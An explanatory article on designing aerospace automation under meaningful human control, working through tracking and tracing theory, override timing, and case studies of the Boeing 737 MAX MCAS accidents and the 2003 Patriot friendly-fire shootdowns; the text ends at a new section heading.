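# Designing autonomous functions under meaningful human control in aerospace systems

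## Autonomous functions and what makes human control meaningful

An autonomous function selects and carries out actions within set limits without a human command for each action. Airliners, fighters, missile batteries and air traffic systems all contain such functions, and many run on conventional software without machine learning. A system is under meaningful human control when it responds to the relevant human reasons and its actions can be traced to people able to answer for them.

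The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the dispute over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. A year later it was a central theme of United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and drones. In aerospace, the practical question is how to specify a function so that pilots, controllers and commanders can understand, direct and stop it, and can fairly be held responsible for the result.

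### A function is not an aircraft

An autopilot holding altitude is a simple example of an autonomous function, and it uses conventional control engineering. The pilot selects 10,000 feet and engages the mode. The autopilot then reads the air pressure, works out the difference between measured and selected altitude, computes a small change of pitch and moves the elevator, the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. It repeats this cycle many times a second without anyone commanding the individual movements.

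Few people would call the aircraft autonomous for that reason. The pilot set the altitude, which an air traffic controller usually assigned, and can select another or disconnect the autopilot with a thumb button. The function also has no information about the mountain ahead.

Calling an aircraft autonomous is a claim about the whole vehicle, and specialists disagree about what would make it true. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* applies several current definitions to Phalanx and Goalkeeper, rapid-fire guns that defend ships at close range. These guns date from the 1970s and use no AI. Once a crew has switched them on, they search for, track and shoot at anything that matches a preset profile of speed and angle of approach, including friendly objects. They are autonomous under the US Department of Defense's definition because they select and engage targets without further human input after activation,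 but not under a framework by the researcher David Kaber, which also requires an agent to set its own goals. Schraagen's answer is that existing weapons have only "bounded autonomy", meaning that people fix the mission, the class of target and the constraints in advance, and the machine acts on its own within those bounds.

Working function by function avoids most of this disagreement. For a function such as altitude hold, it is useful to know what it may do and under what conditions. Those conditions are its operational domain, meaning the airspace, weather, speed, traffic and threats for which engineers designed the function and authorities approved it. Two functions in one cockpit can have quite different domains, and a pilot may be able to stop one easily but have little ability to stop the other.

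### Four stages and three loops

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task go to the person and which to the machine. The usual starting point, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A cockpit traffic display acquires and analyses information but leaves the decision and the manoeuvre to the pilot. Altitude hold performs all four stages, but only for a goal that someone else has set.

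The division matters because automating a stage changes what is left for the person. As Parasuraman and colleagues put it, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A pilot who no longer flies by hand has acquired a new job, which is watching, and people do that job badly over long periods. A single score for the whole machine gives no hint of where this has happened. (European civil aviation guidance grades AI by levels of its own.)

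Public debate much more often uses a cruder vocabulary. A human *in* the loop must approve each action, a human *on* the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human *out* of the loop has neither role during operation. These labels show whether a person has a formal role, but not which of the four stages they take part in, how much time and information they have, or whether they could realistically have answered differently.

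*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) discusses a bombing mission described by the military scholar Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot sets out at night, in cloud and heavy rain, to attack a military compound with GPS-guided bombs. Before take-off, other people have identified the target, chosen the munitions and estimated the harm to bystanders, and the coordinates are already in the aircraft and the weapon. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, an onboard computer proposes the moment of release, and the pilot authorises it. The weather prevents the pilot from checking either the target beforehand or the damage afterwards.

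This pilot is in the loop by any definition, since no bomb falls without the pilot's consent. Umbrello still judges the control not meaningful enough, because the pilot is not clearly aware of the situation. Of the four stages, the pilot takes part in acting and, formally, in deciding, while other people did the sensing and analysing earlier and elsewhere.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person may be present and able to influence part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may lack the information or options to do anything useful. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds the biases that come from how a display presents information. The one that recurs in aviation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.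 Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that some systems run too fast, or on too large a scale, for the supervisor to keep up.

### Tracking and tracing

To define what meaningful human control requires beyond a person's presence, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it would have responded to strong reasons against the act, and if the process is the person's own rather than, say, the effect of brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widened "process" to include the machines through which people act. They turned responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing.

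**Tracking** requires that the system's behaviour follow the relevant human reasons and the facts of the situation. "Follow" has a fairly exact sense, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that another aircraft is on a collision course. A detector tracks P if two conditionals hold:

- if P were true, the detector would register P;
- if P were false, the detector would not register P.

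Both concern what *would* happen across a range of circumstances, so a good record on the test day is not sufficient evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a machine-learning image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by responding to the snow behind the wolves. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf, so it did not track wolves, however well it scored. Probabilistic sensors can still qualify, but somebody has to decide how reliable they must be.

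The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to human reasons as well as to facts. When an air traffic controller clears a flight to climb, the pilot has a new reason and enters a new altitude, and the autopilot's behaviour changes to match. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, classic control theory looks at the causal link between controller and machine, whereas tracking concerns how well the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' intentions and goals. In the tracking sense, operating a machine by hand is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good control.

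The reasons a system responds to need not be the operator's. Many fly-by-wire airliners have envelope protection, software that blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits of speed or angle. When it does, the aircraft responds to the reasons of designers and regulators over those of the pilot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow this, provided the reasons belong to some relevant human in the chain. They also accept the uncomfortable consequence that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot respect the laws of war has it under meaningful control, and is culpable for that reason. Control in this sense is necessary but far from sufficient for a system to be acceptable.

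**Tracing** requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. A drunk driver, for example, cannot drive properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink earlier. With machines, the responsible person may be someone other than the operator. A pilot should check before a flight whether the equipment will let them do their duty. If it will not, and the pilot had no fair way of finding out, responsibility passes to those who designed, inspected or maintained it. Designers therefore owe users a system that they can check in this way.

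Tracing requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, which creates a responsibility gap.

This bears on a long-running disagreement about when control has to happen. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it occurs. Others think that careful targeting procedures before launch can be enough. Umbrello goes further and locates control in the military organisation as a whole. This describes air operations fairly well, but it is hard to reconcile with tracing, because fifty people can each know part of what is going on without any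 one of them both understanding the weapon and feeling answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that current procedures give commanders the understanding it requires.

### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are conditions on a finished system, and an engineer starting a specification needs more practical guidance. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties for this purpose in *Meaningful human control*. Their worked examples, automated cars and hiring software, both use machine learning, but the properties depend little on it.

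*A defined domain of morally loaded situations.* An ordinary operational domain lists the conditions in which a system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want it to also cover where the system ought to work, and want the system kept within those boundaries. For the technical limits, they cite envelope protection and geofencing (a software boundary that a drone will not cross) from aviation. They concede that moral limits are harder to enforce and will stay blurred, so people must remain able to decide that a system should not be used at all.

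The person and the machine each need a workable representation of the task, the surroundings and the other's limits. These representations can differ, but they must be compatible on anything that matters. The dangerous conflict is over who is in charge, as when a driver believes the car is steering but its software has returned steering to the driver.

*Responsibility matched to ability and authority.* Authority is what a person or function is permitted and technically able to do, including whose command prevails in a conflict. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and others:

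responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be held responsible for more than they have authority over, or be given authority over more than they are able to control. Ability depends on tools and, importantly, time. A car that alerts its driver at the last second has reduced the driver's ability to control it, even if the driver formally has final authority.

*Explicit links between human and machine actions.* A forward link exists when people who make morally significant choices, whether in design or operation, know at the time that they are responsible for what the machine does as a result. A backward link exists when an investigator can trace an outcome to the human decisions behind it. Both links depend on records, and the backward link becomes harder to establish as the number of people and interacting components grows.

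These four properties came from structured brainstorming among engineers, philosophers and designers, and the paper offers no experiment showing that systems built this way are under better control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues claim only that a system must have each property, at least to some degree, to be under meaningful human control, and that having all four does not guarantee it.

### A stop button and no time to use it

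In a hypothetical twin-engine aircraft, an autonomous function shuts down an engine when a sensor indicates fire. A warning light comes on, and three seconds later the function cuts the fuel unless the pilot presses a cancel button. The pilot needs about one second to notice the light, five to compare it with the engine's other instruments, and one to press the button, for a total of about seven seconds when only three are available.

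On paper, the pilot is on the loop and has an override, a human action that stops, reverses or replaces what an autonomous function is doing. If a leak of hot air can trip the sensor when there is no fire, the second of Nozick's tracking conditionals fails, because the function registers a fire that does not exist. The override button is meant to correct this error. But a pilot who has no time to judge can only follow a habit of always or never pressing it. Neither habit depends on whether the engine is burning, so the override adds nothing to tracking. Always pressing the button makes things worse, because it also cancels the shutdown when the fire is real.

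The tracing condition gives a less clear result. A well-trained pilot may satisfy its literal wording by understanding the function thoroughly and knowing that others will blame whoever fails to cancel. That result is strange, and Kozlovski reads the condition more strictly, requiring both that the responsible person have suitable training and that the system make it technically feasible to act. On that reading, the pilot does not meet the condition, and tracing leads instead to whoever chose the three-second window.

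The four properties help to locate the fault more precisely. The pilot has more authority than ability, which breaks the ordering, so the pilot's responsibility has to be reduced accordingly. The representations also lack detail, because the pilot sees only a light, while the function has a reading from one sensor that is known to err. The domain includes flight near the ground, where losing a healthy engine is most dangerous. The flight recorder will show that the pilot did not cancel the action, but unless the design file also records who set the delay and why, the backward link will lead to the wrong person.

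Engineers have step-by-step methods for repairing such a specification. They might add a second, independent sensor, lengthen the delay, or disable the function below a certain height. They might also remove the button and state that the manufacturer is responsible for every shutdown. Removing the button would not reduce the pilot's control, because the button only exposes the pilot to blame.

More time would not solve every problem. Schraagen recalls two well-known findings from human-factors research. People lose skills when automation does the task for them, and the better the automation, the less likely they are to take over successfully when it fails. A pilot who has not faced a doubtful fire warning in years may need fifteen seconds to deal with one when only ten are available.

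### Is the phrase too vague to engineer with?

Many people, including some who support the idea of meaningful human control, think the term is too vague. Liu and Xu report that it still has no universally accepted definition, and it does not appear in international humanitarian law. The United States has criticised it as subjective and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is little more precise. The vagueness is a problem for engineers because a requirement must be testable, and "meaningful" gives no criterion that a system could fail.

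As Schraagen describes her argument, the engineer Mary Cummings wants weapons aimed at moving or newly emerging targets to be certified instead of kept under human control. Certification would require rigorous tests showing that the weapon does better than people would in similar circumstances. She makes a strong point about human weakness under time pressure, but certification covers only the conditions that testers anticipated, and it does not by itself establish who is responsible when the weapon meets other conditions. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof worries that a strict reading of meaningful human control could increase civilian deaths. Requiring full awareness of the target area and the means to abort at any moment would rule out whole classes of precision-guided munitions.

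Breaking "meaningful human control" into testable requirements answers the charge that the phrase is vague. For example, the untestable statement "The pilot has meaningful control of the shutdown function" can be replaced with "In a simulator, without prior warning, at least 95 per cent of line pilots cancel a false shutdown in time and let a true one proceed." The three-second design would fail this requirement. The 95 per cent figure is an illustration, and a real one would depend on how bad a wrong shutdown is. Other parts of the phrase lead to tests of what the display shows, where the function switches itself off, and whether the records identify the people who made each design decision.

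This works well for time, information and authority, but less well for the "relevant moral reasons" in the definition of tracking. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that their properties do not translate directly into design guidelines, and that how much of each is sufficient depends on the context. Kozlovski raises the deeper problem that the reasons in a situation may not favor any single action. A drone with a failing battery might ditch in a lake, destroying a costly aircraft, or stretch its glide to a field and pass over a road. If the reasons don't favor one option over the other, no test can show that the drone took the correct one, so a named person has to decide beforehand which it should prefer. The objection that "meaningful human control" is vague is therefore sound when the phrase alone serves as a legal standard, but much weaker against a specification that states its limits,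 times and displays, and names the people who chose them.

### Five questions for every case

Tracking, tracing and the four properties overlap considerably in practice. They reduce to five questions about an actual aircraft, missile battery or controller's display, illustrated here with altitude hold.

1. **What may the function do?** The answer covers the stages it performs, the limits on its actions and its operational domain. Altitude hold may change pitch, within limits, to keep an altitude that the pilot selected.
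2. **Who can stop it?** This means a named role with an override that works, and a rule for whose command prevails. Here it is either pilot, by disconnecting.
3. **How long do they have?** The clock starts at the first sign a person could notice and stops when intervention no longer helps. For a slow drift in cruise that may be minutes, and close to the ground only seconds.
4. **What can they see?** The person needs the state of the function as well as the state of the aircraft: which mode is active, what altitude it is holding, and whether it has disconnected.
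5. **Who answers for the result?** The crew answers for selecting the right altitude and watching the flight. The manufacturer answers for a function that does something its documents do not describe.

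## The 737 MAX stabiliser function that pilots were not told about

The Boeing 737 MAX had an autonomous function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down while a pilot was flying by hand. MCAS used conventional software. Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about it, as Anchorage Daily News reported in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). MCAS contributed to two crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

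### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found during early design that these engines tended to lift the nose at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle exceeds the wing's limit, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added MCAS to counter the tendency. The aim, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

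The original version worked in four steps:

1. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed.
2. It moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail to which the elevator is attached, so that the nose went down.
3. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
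4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. If that sensor stuck at a high value, MCAS never moved the stabiliser back, and it pushed the nose down again five seconds after each correction by the pilots. In the two accidents, the first push lasted nine or ten seconds, which moved the stabiliser about two and a half degrees at the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees a second.

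### More authority, same safety assessment

After the second crash, the FAA convened a panel with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the panel's findings and includes a history of MCAS. Boeing had used an earlier version on a military tanker and first adapted it to the MAX for tight turns at high speed, where the handling might otherwise have failed certification rules. Flight tests then showed unacceptable stall behaviour at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that as well. Because slower air exerts less force on the tail, MCAS had to move the stabiliser further to produce the same effect. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, said MCAS had changed "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

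Revision C of the software requirements had values only for high speed. Revision D added the low-speed values, and Boeing certified the aircraft with Revision E. The system safety assessment covered the requirements only up to Revision C. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later revisions, because Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case. However, the NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after a revision in March 2016 and left its rating unchanged.

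That rating was "major", which covers failures that might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. It ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so its design requirements are weaker. To test the rating, Boeing moved the stabiliser in an engineering simulator as MCAS would and observed how pilots responded. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots faced none of the other warnings that such a fault produces.

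The analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. Boeing examined the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other, and rated the combination catastrophic. Because it had already covered the worst case, it did not update the analysis when it introduced MCAS. It therefore did not analyse MCAS in combination with a false reading from a single sensor, the fault that occurred in both accidents.

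For another MCAS failure, rated "hazardous", the assessment had to show a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. Boeing counted a probability of 10⁻³ that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope:

P(system failure) × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷

The system itself could then fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ and still pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that the guidance that supplied the 10⁻³ was meant for choosing flight tests and did not support this calculation.

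In early 2016, at about the time Revision D gave MCAS more authority, the description of MCAS disappeared from Boeing's draft crew manual. No formal process required operations or human-factors specialists to agree to the removal. The FAA board responsible for pilot training therefore did not fully know about the function and could not judge what to teach the crews who would have to stop it.

### Three flights with a false reading

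The NTSB reconstructed the flights from the preliminary accident reports. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. The speed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. After the crew raised the flaps, the stabiliser function, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down and the crew repeatedly trimmed it back up.

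The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect electric power from the stabiliser trim. When he switched the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he cut it off again. The crew finished the flight by turning the trim wheel by hand. According to the Anchorage Daily News, the presence of a third pilot in the cockpit seems to have been crucial.

The next day a different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. The stick shaker and the disagreeing displays returned as the nose lifted, and the first officer asked a controller to confirm the altitude and later the speed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed up, and about five seconds after they finished it pushed again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended, but the crew had no description of the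 function and so no reason to know this. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they corrected only in part. The aircraft crashed about twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to follow the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure: hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set the stabiliser trim switches to cutout and trim by hand. Pilots also had to leave the switches there for the rest of the flight.

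Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right, and the captain's stick shaker started. With the flaps up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. Three seconds later, the captain partly corrected the trim. About five seconds after his correction ended, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. This time he reversed all of the new movement, but not what remained of the first.

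The crew discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them. That stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the pilots' electric trim while the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the electric trim was probably on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, and all 157 people on board died.

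The crew could then correct the trim only with the hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed and the trim error increase. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce these forces and that the training syllabus did not specifically teach them. It recommended more emphasis on restoring trim electrically before using the cutout switches. The order was essential because a crew that used the cutout switches first could end up with an override that stopped MCAS but left the trim error uncorrected.

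### Four seconds on paper

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, immediately trim against it and, if it continued, follow the runaway procedure. Boeing also concluded that repeated movements were no worse than one, because it expected the crew to restore the trim after each.

The time allowed was four seconds, made up of one second to recognise the fault and three to react. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would move:

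4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing considered that manageable. On flight 302, however, the captain's first trim correction came about twelve seconds after MCAS began to act. By then it had finished its nine-second push and moved the stabiliser about 2.4 degrees, more than twice the assumed amount. (Twelve seconds is the time to the first electric trim correction. He may have pulled on the column sooner.)

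The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the four-second figure, and traced the three-second part to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds and occasionally minutes to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found times well above the guidance, even for events the pilots expected. The guidance was written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it.

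The accident crews had to find the stabiliser problem among several louder ones. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. Its seven recommendations to the FAA, issued in September 2019, would require manufacturers to:

- reassess the 737 MAX and every other US-certified large airliner for which they had assumed a prompt and correct response, counting all the alerts a fault can cause;
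- test assumptions about pilots with validated methods, which the FAA would develop and write into its rules;
- install diagnostic tools that direct crews to the most urgent action.

The seventh recommendation is that the FAA notify foreign regulators. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further on timing by recommending that manufacturers justify a recognition and reaction time for each failure.

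### Was it training and maintenance?

A competing explanation is that better maintenance and better-trained pilots would have prevented the accidents. There is considerable evidence for this in the Lion Air case. The Indonesian investigators concluded in their final report, summarised in AVweb's *Lion Air*, that the replacement sensor was 21 degrees out of calibration, that nobody detected the error, and that the aircraft was unairworthy when it took off. The crew of 28 October had not recorded the continuous stick shaker or their use of the runaway procedure. According to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019), the first officer of flight 610 had shown handling problems in training and did not know the procedures well.

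The Indonesian investigators counted these among nine contributing factors, but they also faulted the design. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes their finding that Boeing's assumptions about crew response were "incorrect" and inconsistent with the "major" rating. They also criticised the reliance on one sensor and the failure to tell pilots about MCAS.

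The Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS, triggered by a false sensor reading, as the probable cause. American and French investigators publicly objected. In its comments, the NTSB argued that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and that the Ethiopians had left out the evidence for this. It also called their finding on missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had told every 737 MAX operator about MCAS four months before the crash.

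The secrecy about MCAS explains much more about flight 610 than about flight 302, whose crew did use the cutout switches. But the bird strike, if it happened, strengthens the case against the design. A badly calibrated sensor at one airline and a broken one at another are unrelated faults, and MCAS responded to both with repeated nose-down commands. Better maintenance at Lion Air would not have protected the Ethiopian aircraft. Better training might have saved either flight, but the safety assessment relied on a crew with ordinary training, and none of the three crews responded as it assumed.

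### What Boeing changed

Airlines could not fly the MAX for about 20 months while Boeing and regulators worked on it. In its statement on the Lion Air final report, Boeing described four changes, each correcting a different failure of control.

MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, so one false reading can no longer trigger it. When the two differ, there is no way to tell from them alone which is wrong, so MCAS stays off and the aircraft loses some of the handling help it was designed to provide. In a short simulator session with MCAS off, the Joint Authorities Technical Review saw nothing unsafe in high-speed turns, but it asked the FAA to examine how the aircraft stalls without MCAS.

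MCAS also activates only once in response to a false reading, so a pilot's correction no longer leads to another push. Its authority is now limited, which restores the pilots' ability to always overcome it with the control column, even when nobody has diagnosed the fault. New manuals and training cover what pilots had not been told. Of the four changes, only this one still depends on what a pilot remembers under stress.

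The five questions give quite different answers for the two versions:

| Question | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | Push the nose down on one sensor's reading, repeatedly | Push the nose down if both sensors agree, once per false reading and within a limit |
| Who can stop it? | Either pilot, briefly with the trim switches or lastingly with the cutout switches, which also disable electric trim | Either pilot, who can also overcome it with the column |
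| How long do they have? | Four seconds by assumption; one captain first trimmed after about twelve | Longer, because the push is limited and does not repeat |
| What can they see? | A moving trim wheel among several other warnings, with no description of MCAS until November 2018 | The wheel and the warnings, with manuals and training that explain MCAS |
| Who answers for the result? | Boeing, for the design and its assumptions; the FAA, for approving them | Boeing, for the limits and sensor logic; crews, for procedures they have trained for |

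It is easier to assign responsibility for MCAS to organisations than to a person. The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people that approved work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 staff. Information about MCAS reached separate groups in fragments, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that fuller FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. These findings make it doubtful that anyone at the FAA met the tracing condition for MCAS when the agency certified the aircraft.

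## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system that can detect, classify and fire at a target without a human command for each shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard. Patriot's software used programmed criteria, not machine learning. Unlike the first 737 MAX pilots, who had no description of MCAS, Patriot crews knew that their system could fire by itself, and they had formal authority to stop it.

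### From radar track to launch

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force normally controls permission to fire. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, divides an engagement into four steps. (John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.)

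1. The radar detects an object, and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions.
2. The crew adds what it knows from other sources and judges whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack.
3. The crew or the software decides to fire.
4. The missile flies to the target. The crew can still abort it in flight.

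In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan, on which these modes fit levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto. Although the levels are adjacent, an unsure operator who does nothing prevents a shot in semi-automatic mode but permits it in automatic mode.

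One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode derived from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where a wrong classification is considerably more likely. Early studies found the logic too "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

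Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles leave too little time for an operator to work through every step. After the war, the Army was confident in the mode and kept using it, despite anecdotes of close calls with friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile struck the aircraft at 17,938 feet. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and the object did not respond to an identification signal. They fired in self-defence,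 as their rules of engagement allowed.

The criteria for that symbol were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. One criterion was the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Because the missing reply had helped trigger the symbol, it was not independent evidence that the symbol was correct.

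Coalition aircraft could answer in Mode 4, which is encrypted, or Mode 1, which is not. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. Ground staff had tested the IFF successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The crew did not know they needed to follow the procedure for flying home with a failed IFF.

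The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation because the battery was working alone, not because of how its software worked.

The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, but neither source explains the discrepancy. It affects how much blame the crew could bear, because the board also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the board found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that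 this crew, though fully trained, had practised more on generic threats than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, units began to put their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted to check each engagement again before firing. The practice created a hidden risk, because an order to ready a launcher could now have the effect of an order to fire.

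In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track on 2 April. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot, and the first available launcher fired. The missile was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

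US Central Command gave a different explanation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the others more convincing, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

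If Central Command's account is right, the stations needed a source of evidence that was not subject to their error, and if Hawley's is right, the director also needed a display that made the firing mode impossible to overlook. In both accounts, the people involved did not know they were shooting at an aircraft.

### How much does automation bias explain?

Hawley considers automation bias, or unwarranted trust in a machine's output, a major cause of both losses, and there is good evidence that the Army encouraged it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but this information was not added to training or procedures, and users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" and described a "blind faith in technology".

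A habit of trust can explain why a crew missed an error, but not what caused the error. The British board listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, and only the one on firing doctrine and training is directly about trust. The board was most definite about the aircraft's IFF, finding that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. It thought a better picture of the airspace would likely have led the crew to identify the Tornado as friendly, and that a route planned around the Patriot batteries might have kept the aircraft out of danger. Without IFF codes or links to the wider airspace picture, even a sceptical crew would have had little way to check the symbol except to wait.

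Automation bias fits Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown fairly well, since several stations accepted the same wrong classification and treated their agreement as confirmation. It fits Hawley's account less well, in which the tactical director accepted a false track but had not yet decided to fire, and the shot followed from a misunderstanding about the mode.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, but it named three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot and other air defence systems did not share and combine their tracks as people had assumed. Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software also suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Joint tests had already identified communications problems in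 telling friend from foe in the early 1990s, according to Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of testing, in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

### Watching a system that is nearly always right

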